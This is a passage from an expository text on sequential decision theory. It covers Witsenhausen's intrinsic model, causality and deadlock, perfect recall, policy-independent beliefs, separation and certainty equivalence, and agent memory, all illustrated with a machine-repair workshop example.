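- an *information field* $\mathcal{I}_a$ for each decision, which contains the events that the decision maker can observe before deciding.

Witsenhausen uses "agent" to mean whoever makes a single decision. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (Buchholtzer and De Lara, 2025) describes an electricity producer who sets prices once a year and a consumer who chooses how much to use each day, so the model has two players but 366 agents. To avoid confusion with agents that act repeatedly, we can speak of decisions instead.

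A *configuration* consists of a state of Nature and one action for every decision. In the repair example, Nature has four states (faulty or sound, combined with the light a test would show), and there are two decisions with two actions each, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. When everything is finite, an information field divides the configurations into blocks. The decision maker knows which block contains the true configuration but not which configuration in that block is the true one.

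At step one the operator knows nothing, so all 16 configurations form one block. At step two there are three blocks: "tested, red" with 4 configurations, "tested, green" with 4 and "skipped" with 8. A rule must be *measurable* with respect to the information field, which here means it prescribes the same action for every configuration in a block. The operator therefore has 2 possible rules for step one and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for step two, which gives 2 × 8 = 16 strategies.

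With continuous quantities, measurability can also rule out decision rules that have no expected payoff. Heymann and colleagues give the example of a bargainer who receives an offer between 0 and 1 and accepts it if it lies in some set $A$. Some sets are so irregular that they have no probability, and if $A$ is one of them, the bargainer's expected payoff is undefined. If the information field excludes such sets, a rule that uses one is not measurable and so is not allowed.

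The outcome is a configuration that agrees with all the rules at once. If $\lambda_a$ is the rule for decision $a$, then

$$u_a = \lambda_a(\omega, u) \quad \text{for every decision } a,$$

where $u$ is the list of all the actions. Heymann and colleagues call a model *playable* if these equations have exactly one solution for every state of Nature and every choice of rules. Witsenhausen's word was *solvable*.

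If the operator's information at step two included the choice made at step two, the rule "run if running, repair if repairing" would have two solutions, and the rule "run if repairing, repair if running" would have none. Witsenhausen stated that a playable model cannot contain such *self-information*, and Heymann and colleagues prove it. Suppose two configurations differ only in decision $a$, and whoever makes that decision can tell them apart. Let every other rule be constant, prescribing the action that both configurations share. Let rule $a$ prescribe the first configuration's action whenever the information matches the first configuration, and the second configuration's action otherwise. Both configurations then satisfy all the equations, so the solution is not unique and the model is not playable.

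### When the order depends on events

The intrinsic model has no built-in time order, so any order in which agents act follows from what each agent knows. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, give the example of a leader who observes at most Nature's move and a follower who also observes the leader's decision. The follower cannot act first, because it would have to know a decision the leader had not yet made.

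In other systems, the order in which agents act varies. Suppose two mechanics each look after one hall. The mechanic whose hall has the first breakdown acts first and leaves a note for the other. Wherever that breakdown occurs, the mechanics can act in an order that gives each the necessary information in time. Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel (2022), in *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited*, call such systems *non-sequential* and point out that most of the literature deals with a fixed order.

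Witsenhausen's condition of *causality* says when a varying order makes sense. There must be a function $\varphi$ that assigns an order of decisions to every configuration. At each stage, what the next decision maker can tell apart must depend only on Nature and on the decisions already taken. Formally, let $\kappa$ be the order of the decisions so far, with $a$ as the latest one and $\kappa^-$ as those before it. For every event $G$ in $\mathcal{I}_a$, the set

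$$\{h \in G : \varphi(h) \text{ begins with } \kappa\}$$

must depend only on Nature and the decisions in $\kappa^-$. The decision maker need not know how many others have already acted. An agent that takes turns with its environment meets the condition automatically, since its order is fixed and it receives no observations from the future.

Every causal system is playable, because we can go through the decisions in order and each rule's input is available when we reach it. The converse is false. Witsenhausen constructed a counterexample with only three decisions, which Heymann and colleagues present as a story about clapping hands.

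Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each extends either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. When two people's hands touch, the third person hears a clap. Each person's action $u$ is 1 if they reach toward the next person in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice, and 0 if they reach toward the previous one. Bob's and Carol's hands touch when $u_B = 1$ and $u_C = 0$, so Alice hears a clap when $u_B(1-u_C) = 1$. Similarly, Bob hears a clap when $u_C(1-u_A) = 1$, and Carol hears one when $u_A(1-u_B) = 1$.

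Suppose all three follow the rule "forward after a clap, backward after silence". If Alice reached forward, Bob's and Carol's hands must have touched, so Bob reached forward too. But Bob reaches forward only if Carol's and Alice's hands touched, which is impossible because Carol's hand was touching Bob's. So Alice cannot have reached forward, and by the same reasoning neither can Bob or Carol. If all three reach backward, no hands touch and everyone hears silence, which is consistent with the rule. This is the only solution, and every other combination of rules has exactly one solution too.

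Still, the game cannot start, because Alice must first know whether there has been a clap. Silence at the start might mean that Bob's and Carol's hands have missed each other, or just that Bob and Carol have not moved yet. They are waiting in the same way, so the system is in *deadlock*. Mrani-Zentar and colleagues prove that a system is causal if and only if it is free from deadlock, for both finite and continuous sets of actions. A model can therefore have a unique solution and still describe something that people or machines could not carry out.

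### Information structures and perfect recall

The *information structure* of a system is the collection of its information fields. If one agent takes all the decisions, and $\mathcal{I}_t$ is its information at decision $t$, then it has *perfect recall* when

$$\mathcal{I}_{t-1} \vee \mathcal{A}_{t-1} \subset \mathcal{I}_t.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{t-1}$ contains the events that concern the agent's actions up to $t-1$, and $\vee$ combines two fields into the smallest field that contains both. In words, the agent still knows what it knew at the previous decision, and also knows what it has done. Decision rules of the form $d_t(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$ assume this.

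The operator has perfect recall, because the lights and the blank display reveal whether there was a test. Now suppose a loose wire leaves the display blank after some tests, and the operator doesn't remember which button was pressed. The operator has forgotten an action but no observation. The kernel $q$ permits this because its inputs do not include the action. An operator who chose by a definite rule could work out the action from the earlier memory state. An operator who tossed a coin could not, unless the toss was made part of the memory update, which records it.

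When several people decide, or one agent acts through several parts, control theorists distinguish the following structures.

| Information structure | Condition | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| classical | each decision maker knows everything that earlier ones knew | one operator with perfect recall |
| partially nested | if an earlier decision affects what a later decision maker knows, the later one also knows what the earlier one knew | two mechanics in separate halls, whose work does not affect what the other sees |
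| nonclassical | an earlier decision affects what a later decision maker knows, but the later one does not know what the earlier one knew | a day mechanic sees the test light and leaves the machine on or off; a night operator sees only whether it is on |

A classical structure is always partially nested, but the example of the two mechanics shows that a partially nested structure need not be classical. In the nonclassical example, the switch can carry a message. If the two workers agree that "on" means green, the night operator learns the colour of the light without seeing it. Without such an agreement, the switch may reveal nothing. What the night operator can infer depends on the day mechanic's decision rule, so it is hard to plan one decision at a time. Witsenhausen's two-stage "counterexample" of 1968 also has a nonclassical structure. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control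 via Change of Measure* (2025) points out that dynamic programming does not apply to it because the second decision maker does not see both observations.

### What remains unknown

An agent with perfect recall knows its whole history but not the hidden state. After a red light, the machine is faulty with probability 0.27/0.41, or 0.66. The operator's belief state is the pair (0.66, 0.34), the probabilities of "faulty" and "sound". Running the machine would show whether it is faulty. Every repaired machine works, so repairing it would leave the probability that it had been faulty at 0.66.

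The agent also doesn't know what it would have observed if it had acted differently, though it can sometimes make a good guess. An operator who skips the test, runs the machine and sees it fail knows that it was faulty, and so knows that a test would have shown red with probability 0.9. But no strategy can answer some questions of this kind. Suppose two test devices each show red for half of all machines, and using either one erases the traces the other needs. In one possible environment the two devices would always have agreed about a given machine, and in another they would always have disagreed. Every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of observations in both environments, so they have the same system model, and the difference cannot matter to an agent whose payoff depends only on its history.

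Other differences between environments do matter, but only an agent that changes its behaviour can discover them. Consider these two:

- *Faulty on arrival.* This is the original repair example, where 30 per cent of the machines are faulty before anyone touches them.
- *Broken by the test.* All machines arrive sound, but the test overloads 30 per cent of them and makes them faulty just before the light comes on.

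An operator who always tests sees the same histories with the same probabilities in both environments. Repairing after red and not after green gives an expected payoff of 7.56 in both. An operator who never tests and always runs the machine would get 7 per machine in the first environment and 10 in the second. If the test breaks the machines, the operator who always tests earns 2.44 less per machine than one who never tests, and cannot discover this even with perfect recall and a longer record.

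Running a few machines without testing them would help the agent tell the two environments apart. One failure rules out the second environment, where untested machines always work. Ten successes in a row have probability 1 in that environment and $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03, if 30 per cent of machines are faulty on arrival. The agent loses at most 0.56 per machine on average by running this experiment, the difference between 7.56 and 7.

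### Whether an agent can predict its own present choice

While the operator is deciding between running and repairing, the choice is also unsettled. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that the operator should not assign probabilities to that choice, a view known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent does not give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, prefers a different weak thesis, on which the agent must regard each option as a serious possibility. The two weak theses differ because an event can have probability 0 and still be possible, like any particular infinite sequence of red and green lights.

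Spohn's basic reason is that these probabilities have no use. After a red light, running the machine is worth 3.4 on average and repairing it is worth 6, leaving aside the cost of the test. The operator compares the two figures, and neither depends on the probability that the operator will run the machine.

Spohn and Levi also argue from betting. They take a person's probability for an event to be the *betting rate*, the ratio of price to stake at which the person would accept either side of a bet. Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument with numbers that we can apply to the workshop. Suppose someone offers the operator a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if the operator runs the machine. The net gain of 5 raises the value of running from 3.4 to 8.4, which is more than the 6 for repairing, so the operator should take the bet and run the machine. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio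 but raises the value of running only to 5.4, so the operator should decline. The decision depends on the net gain and not on the ratio, so there is no betting rate and hence no probability. Rabinowicz replies that the operator should take the first bet only if certain to run the machine afterwards. This requires operators to be certain of their own rationality, which the weak thesis forbids if they can work out what is rational.

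Levi's argument combines the bet and the action into a single choice. Suppose the bet is on repairing, with price $P$ and stake $S$. The operator now has four options:

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| repair and bet | $6 + S - P$ |
| repair without betting | 6 |
| run and bet | $3.4 - P$ |
| run without betting | 3.4 |

Repairing and taking the bet is at least as good as anything else at every price up to $S$. The betting rate is therefore 1, so the operator is certain that they will repair. By the weak thesis, running is no longer an available option. The same would happen in every decision, so a theory of rational choice would never have any options to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the operator has probabilities for the options.

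In response, Rabinowicz compares the operator with a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, an operator who is willing to repair and bet is not necessarily willing to bet. Levi answers that a bet considered apart from the action belongs to a situation in which the agent is no longer deliberating about that action.

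This exchange depends on how probabilities are linked to bets. Levi concedes that an agent can coherently have probabilities for its own options, but holds that they are useless for deliberation. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, consider much of the disagreement terminological. Frank Ramsey defined degrees of belief by a person's choices among gambles. A gamble on the choice the person is now making only adds a reward to one of the options, so it cannot measure a belief. A broader definition easily restores these probabilities. Liu and Price imagine an agent with a digital assistant that forecasts the agent's actions, and they count the assistant's forecasts as the agent's own wherever the agent has none.

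James Joyce, a critic of Levi, holds that deliberating agents may disregard evidence about what they are likely to do. Liu and Price find more agreement on this principle. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the thesis more firmly and suggests many theoretical uses for the disputed probabilities.

An agent might use probabilities for its own actions in Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the probabilities of its consequences given that action. If the probability of a consequence $B$ given an action $A$, $P(B \mid A)$, is defined as $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(A)$, an agent without a probability for $A$ cannot calculate it. Rabinowicz answers that an agent can have the conditional probability without having the other two. A system model consists of conditional probabilities of this kind.

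The agent's other probabilities can fill this gap, though. Rabinowicz points out that conditional probabilities in both directions determine the unconditional ones. In the workshop that uses serial numbers, 50 per cent of the tested machines are faulty and 10 per cent of the untested ones. The workshop tests 5/6 of the faulty machines and 5/14 of the sound ones. These figures are consistent only if the probability of a test is 0.5. An operator who believed all of them would therefore have a probability for testing, whether or not it was useful.

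The ban on self-information in the intrinsic model is a weaker requirement than the strong thesis. It rules out a decision rule that takes its own output as an input, but it allows an estimate of that output from other information. The timing of deliberation also matters. An operator who has settled on "repair if red" can predict with certainty that a repair will follow a red light. This is consistent with Levi, who allows agents to assign probabilities to their future choices. The operator deliberated earlier, when choosing the strategy, and could not usefully predict the strategy at that time.

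### Actions and observations without fixed turns

In the models so far, the agent and the environment take turns. This is often a good approximation, because neither changes much between its turns if the steps are short enough. It works less well for an agent that thinks for a long time, starts a task that continues in the background, or receives messages at irregular intervals.

*Engagement Process* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) proposes a model without strict turn-taking, in which time is divided into short ticks. At each tick the agent starts a set of actions and receives a set of observations, and either set may be empty. Ordinary turn-taking is the special case with one action and one observation per tick. A POMDP could represent the same situations by including unfinished processes in its hidden state, and the paper does not claim that its model can express more. The advantage of the new model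 is that the history shows when actions start and observations arrive. The agent may have to act before the results of its earlier actions have arrived, but it knows that they are still missing.

In one experiment by Li and colleagues, an agent chooses among five modes of deliberation for a task with a deadline. Slower modes are more accurate. The researchers trained one agent in an environment where deliberation took no time and another where the clock kept running, then tested both with the clock running. The agent trained without a clock chose the slowest mode in 94 per cent of tasks and ran out of time in 79 per cent. The agent trained with a clock chose the slowest mode in 21 per cent and never ran out of time. Deliberation here affects the environment even when the same action follows, which violates isolation unless the model counts waiting as an action.

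## Why beliefs about the hidden state need not depend on the strategy

An operator who has seen a red light believes that the machine is faulty with probability 0.66. This probability depends on the fault rate and the test's accuracy, but not on why the operator ran the test. An operator who tests every machine and one who tosses a coin to decide whether to test should therefore hold the same belief after seeing the same light. The same is true of any agent with perfect recall, so a designer can work out what the agent should believe before deciding how it should act.

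### The strategy cancels in Bayes' rule

Take the joint probability of a hidden state and a history. With the kernels $\tau$ for the dynamics and $\sigma$ for sensing, it is

$$P^{\pi}(s_t, h_t) = \Big[\prod_{k=1}^{t} d_k(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\Big] \times E(s_t, h_t), \qquad E(s_t, h_t) = \sum_{s_0, \dots, s_{t-1}} P(s_0) \prod_{k=1}^{t} \tau(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)\,\sigma(o_k \mid s_k).$$

The belief state $b_t$ is this quantity divided by its own sum over the hidden states. The strategy's factor is the same for every hidden state, so it cancels:

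$$b_t(s) = \frac{P^{\pi}(s, h_t)}{\sum_{s'} P^{\pi}(s', h_t)} = \frac{E(s, h_t)}{\sum_{s'} E(s', h_t)}.$$

The right-hand side contains the actions, because $\tau$ depends on them, but not the probabilities with which the agent chose them. This property is called *policy independence*. Witsenhausen, who devised the intrinsic model, treated it in general form in a 1975 paper on conditional expectations. For a single controller with perfect recall, Gupta and Murray's *Lecture Summary* describes the conditional distribution of the state as "independent of the design γ of the controller".

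If the operator always tests, "faulty and red" has probability 0.27 and "sound and red" has probability 0.14. If the operator tests on a coin flip, the probabilities are 0.135 and 0.07, and if the operator tests one machine in a hundred, they are 0.0027 and 0.0014. In all three cases, the probability of a fault is 0.66 after a red light and 0.03/0.59, or 0.05, after a green one. If the operator never tests, the fraction for a red light that includes the probability of testing is 0/0, but the fraction without it still gives 0.66. An agent that knows the system model can therefore work out what it would believe after histories that its current strategy rules out. It needs these beliefs when it considers changing the strategy.

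The cancellation depends on the system model staying the same whatever the strategy. The supplier who reads maintenance plans sends worse machines to a workshop that never tests than to one that tosses a coin to decide whether to test. $P(s_0)$ therefore depends on the strategy, so the two operators should hold different beliefs after "skip, blank".

Policy independence also depends on what the history includes. We could move the strategy's factor outside the sum because each decision rule used only the history. The operator who tests machines with odd serial numbers uses the serial number, which is not in the history. In that workshop, a machine that shows red is faulty with probability 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. If we add the serial number to the history as an observation, policy independence holds again. An odd-numbered machine that shows red is then faulty with probability 0.82, and an even-numbered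 one with probability 0.33, whatever rule led to the test. An agent that forgets what it based an earlier action on has the same problem, which a later section covers.

The history has to include the actions as well as the observations. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, point out that a belief conditioned on the observations alone depends on the strategy, while one that also conditions on past actions does not. This applies even to a deterministic strategy, because working out the actions from the observations requires knowing the strategy. Suppose an inspector knows only that the light was red and that the machine then worked. The probability that the machine was faulty on arrival is 0.66 if the operator's strategy is to repair after red, 0 if it is to run the machine, and 0.135/0.275, or 0.49, if it is to toss a coin between the two. An inspector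 who also sees the second action can assign 0.66 after a repair and 0 after a run without knowing the strategy.

*The Bayesian Agent* defines belief by the observations alone, and its update formula averages over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by the action policy. This formula is correct for an agent that randomizes its actions and doesn't remember which ones it took.

The strategy affects which histories occur, but not the belief after a given history. An operator who always tests ends up with a fault probability of 0.66 in 41 per cent of cases and 0.05 in the rest, while one who never tests stays at 0.30. The average is 0.30 for both, because the expected belief after a test equals the belief before it.

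### Updating one step at a time

The agent doesn't have to go back over the whole history after each observation. The sum $E(s_t, h_t)$ contains $E(s_{t-1}, h_{t-1})$, so the new belief follows from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation:

$$b_t(s') = \frac{\sigma(o_t \mid s') \sum_{s} \tau(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_{t-1}(s)}{\sum_{s''} \sigma(o_t \mid s'') \sum_{s} \tau(s'' \mid s, a_t)\, b_{t-1}(s)}.$$

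The inner sum predicts how the action changes the hidden state. Multiplying by $\sigma$ corrects the prediction using the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the operator tests the same machine repeatedly and the errors are independent, each red light multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each green light divides them by 8. If the odds start at 3 to 7, two red lights raise the probability of a fault to 0.90, while one red and one green lower it to 0.19 in either order. Ten tests can produce 1,024 different sequences of lights but only eleven different beliefs, because only the number of red lights matters.

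If a fault-free machine has a 0.1 probability of developing a fault overnight, the prediction step raises the probability of a fault from 0.05 after a green light in the evening to 0.15 the next morning. Observations become less informative about the machine's current state as they age, and the update accounts for this without recording when each one was made.

The belief state can replace the history because the probability of the next observation, which is the denominator of the update formula, depends on the history only through $b_t$. Two histories with the same belief therefore give the same probabilities of future observations for every sequence of actions, and a continuation that is best after one is best after the other. Kara and Yüksel describe the result as a fully observed Markov decision process whose state is the belief. In the talk *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Mahajan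 (2025) credits the idea to Ruslan Stratonovich in 1960 and Karl Johan Åström in 1965.

In the reduced problem for the repair example, let $b$ be the probability of a fault at step two. Running the machine is worth $10(1-b)$ and repairing it is worth 6, so the operator should repair whenever $b$ exceeds 0.4. The operator does not need to remember how many tests led to the value of $b$.

### What a summary has to predict

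The belief state is not the only summary that can do this. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, consider any memory state $m_t$ that the agent can update from its previous value, the latest action and the latest observation. They call it an *information state* if it meets two conditions for every history and action:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid h_t, a_{t+1}] = R(m_t, a_{t+1}), \qquad P(m_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_{t+1}) = Q(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_{t+1}).$$

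An information state is a summary of the history that is as good as the full history for predicting the reward and the summary's own next value. An agent that acts on an information state can do as well as one that uses the full history, and can find its best strategy by backward induction.

Neither condition is enough alone. A memory that always contains the same symbol predicts its own next value perfectly but gives no information about the reward. A memory that records only whether a machine is working today may predict today's payoff, but the memory's value tomorrow also depends on how worn the machine is.

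Predicting the next observation is sufficient for the second condition, because the agent computes its next memory state from that observation, but it isn't necessary. If the display also showed the outdoor temperature, the operator could ignore it and would not need a summary that predicts it. The last light alone is not an information state under repeated testing. A machine that has shown red and then green is faulty with probability 0.19, while one that has shown green twice is faulty with probability below 0.01.

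### Three claims that sound alike

Invariance is a claim about the world, whereas *separation of estimation and control* is a claim about the best strategy. Separation means that some optimal strategy uses the history only through an estimate of the hidden state, so an engineer can design the estimator and the controller separately. Some authors allow the estimate to be the whole belief state, but Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, reserve the term for strategies that use only the average value of the state given the history. *Certainty equivalence* is the stronger property that the best action is the one that would be best if there were no noise and the estimate were the true state.

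The standard case in which all three hold is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. Let $s_t$ be the difference between a room's temperature and the desired one, $a_t$ the heating or cooling, and $o_t$ a noisy thermometer reading:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + a_t + v_t, \qquad o_t = s_t + w_t.$$

The disturbances $v_t$ and the measurement errors $w_t$ are independent and normally distributed. Each step costs $q s_t^2 + r a_t^2$. At the last step, let $\hat{s}$ be the mean of the controller's belief about the current temperature difference, $\Sigma$ its variance, and $V$ the variance of the disturbance. The expected cost of action $a$ is

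$$q(\hat{s} + a)^2 + r a^2 + q(\Sigma + V),$$

which is lowest at $a = -q\hat{s}/(q+r)$. A controller that knew the true temperature would use the same formula with $s$ in place of $\hat{s}$. Uncertainty raises the cost by $q(\Sigma + V)$ but does not change the best action.

The same argument works for earlier steps if the action cannot change the later values of $\Sigma$. With $q = r = 1$, the controller should correct half of the estimated difference at the last step, 60 per cent at the step before and about 61.5 per cent at the one before that. These fractions do not depend on the quality of the thermometer, which affects only the estimator. The estimator, a set of equations known as the Kalman filter, does not depend on the costs $q$ and $r$.

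Part of the reason the action can't change $\Sigma$ is that the controller remembers its actions and knows exactly how much each one has shifted the temperature. It can therefore subtract their total effect from both the temperature and the estimate, which leaves the error for an uncontrolled room. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) write in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* that early authors often took this subtraction as the whole proof. It is incomplete because the estimate for the uncontrolled room is based on readings from the controlled one, and these might carry different information from an uncontrolled room's readings.

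With discrete steps, we can show by induction that the controller can recover the readings an uncontrolled room would have given. The first action doesn't depend on any reading, so the controller can subtract its effect from the first reading. The result determines the second action, whose effect the controller can subtract in turn, and so on. In continuous time, control and measurement influence each other without delay, so there are no separate steps for the induction. Georgiou and Lindquist instead consider only control laws for which the feedback equations have exactly one solution for every path of the noise. This resembles Witsenhausen's playability condition.

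Certainty equivalence fails in the repair example. An operator who treated the more likely condition as certain would run a machine with a fault probability of 0.45, even though running it is worth 5.5 and repairing it is worth 6. The operator would also never pay for a test, because a test has no value if the condition is already certain.

| Claim | Repair example | Heated room |
|---|---|---|
| invariance: the system model is the same for every strategy | true if the supplier ignores maintenance plans | true if the weather and the thermometer do not respond to the control program |
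| separation: some best strategy uses only an estimate of the hidden state | true, with the probability of a fault as the estimate | true, with the mean temperature difference as the estimate |
| certainty equivalence: that strategy treats the estimate as the true state | false | true |

### Actions that bring information

An action has a *dual effect* if it influences both the hidden state and the agent's later uncertainty about it. The test is an extreme case because it changes only the uncertainty, not the machine. If we write 1 for a faulty machine and 0 for a sound one, the variance of the operator's belief is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 without a test. With a test, the variance is 0.22 after red and 0.05 after green, or 0.12 on average. The test costs 0.5 but is worth more than that, since the best strategy with a test earns 7.56 and the best without one earns 7.

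This is consistent with policy independence, because the operator's belief depends on whether there was a test but not on the rule that led to it. It is also consistent with separation, provided that the control part accounts for how each action will change later beliefs. An engineer who separates estimation from control and then ignores the value of information has in effect assumed certainty equivalence.

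In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse considered systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and any kind of sensor. They stated that certainty equivalence holds for all cost weights if and only if the actions cannot affect the variance of the estimation error. Derpich and Yüksel found a mistake in one direction of the proof and gave a counterexample. In it, the state starts with mean 0, the sensor shows nothing at step one, and at step two it shows only whether the state is positive or negative. A push in either direction at step one makes the sign easier to guess and so less informative. The error therefore depends on the action, but it is smallest when the action is 0, which is also the certainty-equivalent choice. It remains true that certainty equivalence holds if actions have no influence on the error.

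### When the agent lacks the model or cannot hold the belief

Beliefs that don't depend on the strategy still depend on the system model. An operator who thinks only 10 per cent of machines are faulty puts the probability of a fault at 0.33 after a red light. This is below the threshold of 0.4, so the operator runs every machine and earns 6.5 on average instead of 7.56. Sinha and Mahajan list this dependence as one of two limits of belief-based strategies. The other is the computation they require, which can be too much for the small processors in robots.

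The error from a wrong starting belief sometimes shrinks over time. Kara and Yüksel compare an agent that starts with a wrong belief to one that starts with the right belief, where both share the rest of the model and receive the same observations. Their average disagreement is multiplied at each step by at most $(1 - \delta_\tau)(2 - \delta_\sigma)$, so it shrinks if this factor is below 1, provided the mistaken agent has not ruled out anything possible. Here $\delta_\tau$ is the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from two different current states, and $\delta_\sigma$ is the same for observations. Suppose the operator tests one machine every day, and each night the workshop secretly replaces it with a new delivery with probability 1/2. Then $\delta_\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta_\sigma = 0.3$, so the factor is 0.85. When old information matters less over time, as it does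 here, an agent that remembers only a window of recent observations loses little.

Such a window is an example of what Sinha and Mahajan call an *agent state*, a memory state the agent can update without knowing the system model. The hidden layer of a recurrent neural network is another. An *agent-state strategy* chooses each action from the agent state alone. The belief state is also a memory state that a strategy can use to choose actions, but the agent needs the system model to update it.

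If the agent state is not an information state, a rule that changes over time can do better than any fixed rule, and a fixed rule that randomises can do better than any fixed rule that does not. Sinha and Mahajan give an example of each. For the first, they describe a row of numbered cells in which the agent sees only whether its cell is odd or even. In cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the right. In all other cells, action 1 does so. The wrong action gives a reward of −1 and sends the agent back to cell 1. An agent that can change its rule at each step can follow the correct sequence of actions and never make a mistake. The best fixed rule repeatedly gets the first two cells right and the third wrong. If each step's reward counts for 90 per cent of the one before, the changing rule earns 10 in total and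 the best fixed rule about 4.

Mahajan explains that planning is harder here because the agent may not know at one step what it knew at the step before, so its successive decisions resemble those of different people with different information. A designer can still plan for the agent by tracking the joint distribution of the hidden state and the agent state. However, that distribution depends on the decision rules chosen so far, so policy independence no longer holds.

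### What a capable agent has to remember

The belief state is sufficient for acting well, but an agent might manage with less information. Two works from 2026 examine what the agent's memory must contain. Both argue that an agent makes mistakes if its memory merges two situations that call for different actions.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) tests an agent with bets on whether an event will follow a given sequence of actions. The agent's *regret* is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible. Suppose the operator remembers only the last light and must bet on whether a machine will work if run unrepaired. The machine works with probability 0.10 after two reds and 0.81 after a green and then a red. Both histories end in red, so the operator has to bet the same way after each. Betting on "works" gives a regret of 0.89 after two reds and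 0 after green then red, while betting on "fails" gives 0 and 0.76, so the average regret over the two histories is at least 0.38.

Nayebi's theorem generalises this. Draw pairs of histories that end in the same observation, together with bets, at random. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent's memory merges the pair and that the event has a probability of at least $1/2 + \mu$ after one history and at most $1/2 - \mu$ after the other. The average regret is then at least

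$$q \cdot \frac{2\mu}{1 + 2\mu}.$$

With $q = 1$ and $\mu = 0.3$, the bound is 0.375, just below the operator's 0.38. If the histories never require opposite confident bets, $q$ is 0 and the theorem imposes no requirement on the memory.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that may find itself in any of several environments, or *domains*, and must pursue various goals without being told which domain it is in. Their theorem says that the agent's memory must have different probability distributions in two domains when it reaches a certain state, under these conditions:

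- the domain is fixed during an episode, and the agent would see everything relevant if it knew the domain;
- the agent uses the same rule in all domains to get from its memory and goal to an action;
- for some goal, every nearly optimal strategy reaches the state with probability at least $\rho$, at a time no later than $T$ in each domain;
- the good actions there are different in the two domains, and each is better by at least $\Delta$ than every action outside its own domain's good set;
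- for every goal and domain, the agent's total expected reward falls short of the best possible in that domain by less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\gamma^{T}\Delta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step.

Each wrong action at the shared state adds at least $\Delta$ to the agent's loss, so an agent with such a small total loss must choose a good action there more than half the time in each domain. No action is good in both domains, and the agent's choice depends only on its memory and goal, so its memory cannot have the same distribution in both.

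The last condition is very strict because it compares the agent with one that knew the domain from the start. The agent's total loss while finding out which domain it is in must be less than half the loss from one mistake. In one of the two environments, machines are faulty on arrival, and in the other, the test breaks them. An operator can tell the environments apart by running untested machines, but if the machines are faulty on arrival, even one such trial is a mistake that loses 0.56, twice the theorem's limit. The theorem would apply if a notice at the entrance stated which kind of workshop this was and the operator had to remember it.

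Yamin and colleagues' experiment has the same difficulty. Their agent walks along a corridor to a fork, where "up" and "down" are swapped in one of the two domains. Nothing in the corridor shows which domain it is, so no agent can meet the last condition on its first visit to the fork. The experiment still illustrates the general idea, because a simple classifier could identify the domain from the memory of agents that had tried one arm and come back. Its accuracy was 97 to 100 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an agent without memory. The agents with memory reached the goal in 75 to 88 per cent of episodes, while the agent without memory reached it in 19 per cent.

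These theorems require the memory to keep certain distinctions, which is much less than a full belief state. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting need not reveal the agent's probabilities, since an operator bets on "works" whether its probability is 0.81 or 0.95. To recover them, one has to offer the agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known chances of winning. If the agent makes no mistakes on ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, its choices reveal each probability with a mean squared error of at most 0.0025. Yamin and colleagues similarly show that one can approximately reconstruct the probabilities of the next state from an agent's memory if the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for a wide range of one-step goals. That premise is close to the conclusion, because the value of an action for a one-step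 goal is an average over the possible next states.

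## How decision rules combine into a strategy

Whether a test is worth running depends on what the operator will do after seeing the light. So we have to judge the decision rules together, as a strategy, even though the operator applies them one at a time.

### Counting the strategies

A deterministic strategy assigns one action to every history at which the agent has to choose. If $A(h)$ is the set of actions available after history $h$, the number of deterministic strategies is the product of the sizes of these sets:

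$$\prod_{h} |A(h)|.$$

The operator chooses between two actions at each of four histories: at the start, after a red light, after a green light and after skipping the test. This gives $2^4 = 16$ strategies, the same number as in Witsenhausen's model.

Many of these strategies lead to the same behaviour. An operator who tests never uses the instruction for a skipped test, so changing that instruction does not affect what happens. The textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) calls two strategies *behaviourally equivalent* if they allow the same histories and prescribe the same actions at those histories. A class of equivalent strategies is a *reduced strategy*. To count the full strategies in a class, we multiply the numbers of actions available at the histories that the class rules out. Testing rules out one history, so each of the four ways of responding to the light corresponds to two full strategies.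 Skipping rules out two histories, so "skip and run" and "skip and repair" each correspond to four. The 16 strategies therefore reduce to six.

The *value* of a strategy is its expected payoff,

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{h_T} P^{\pi}(h_T)\, r(h_T),$$

where the sum runs over complete histories and $r(h_T)$ is the payoff of a history.

| Behaviour | Number of full strategies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| test, repair after red, run after green | 2 | 7.56 |
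| test, run after either light | 2 | 6.50 |
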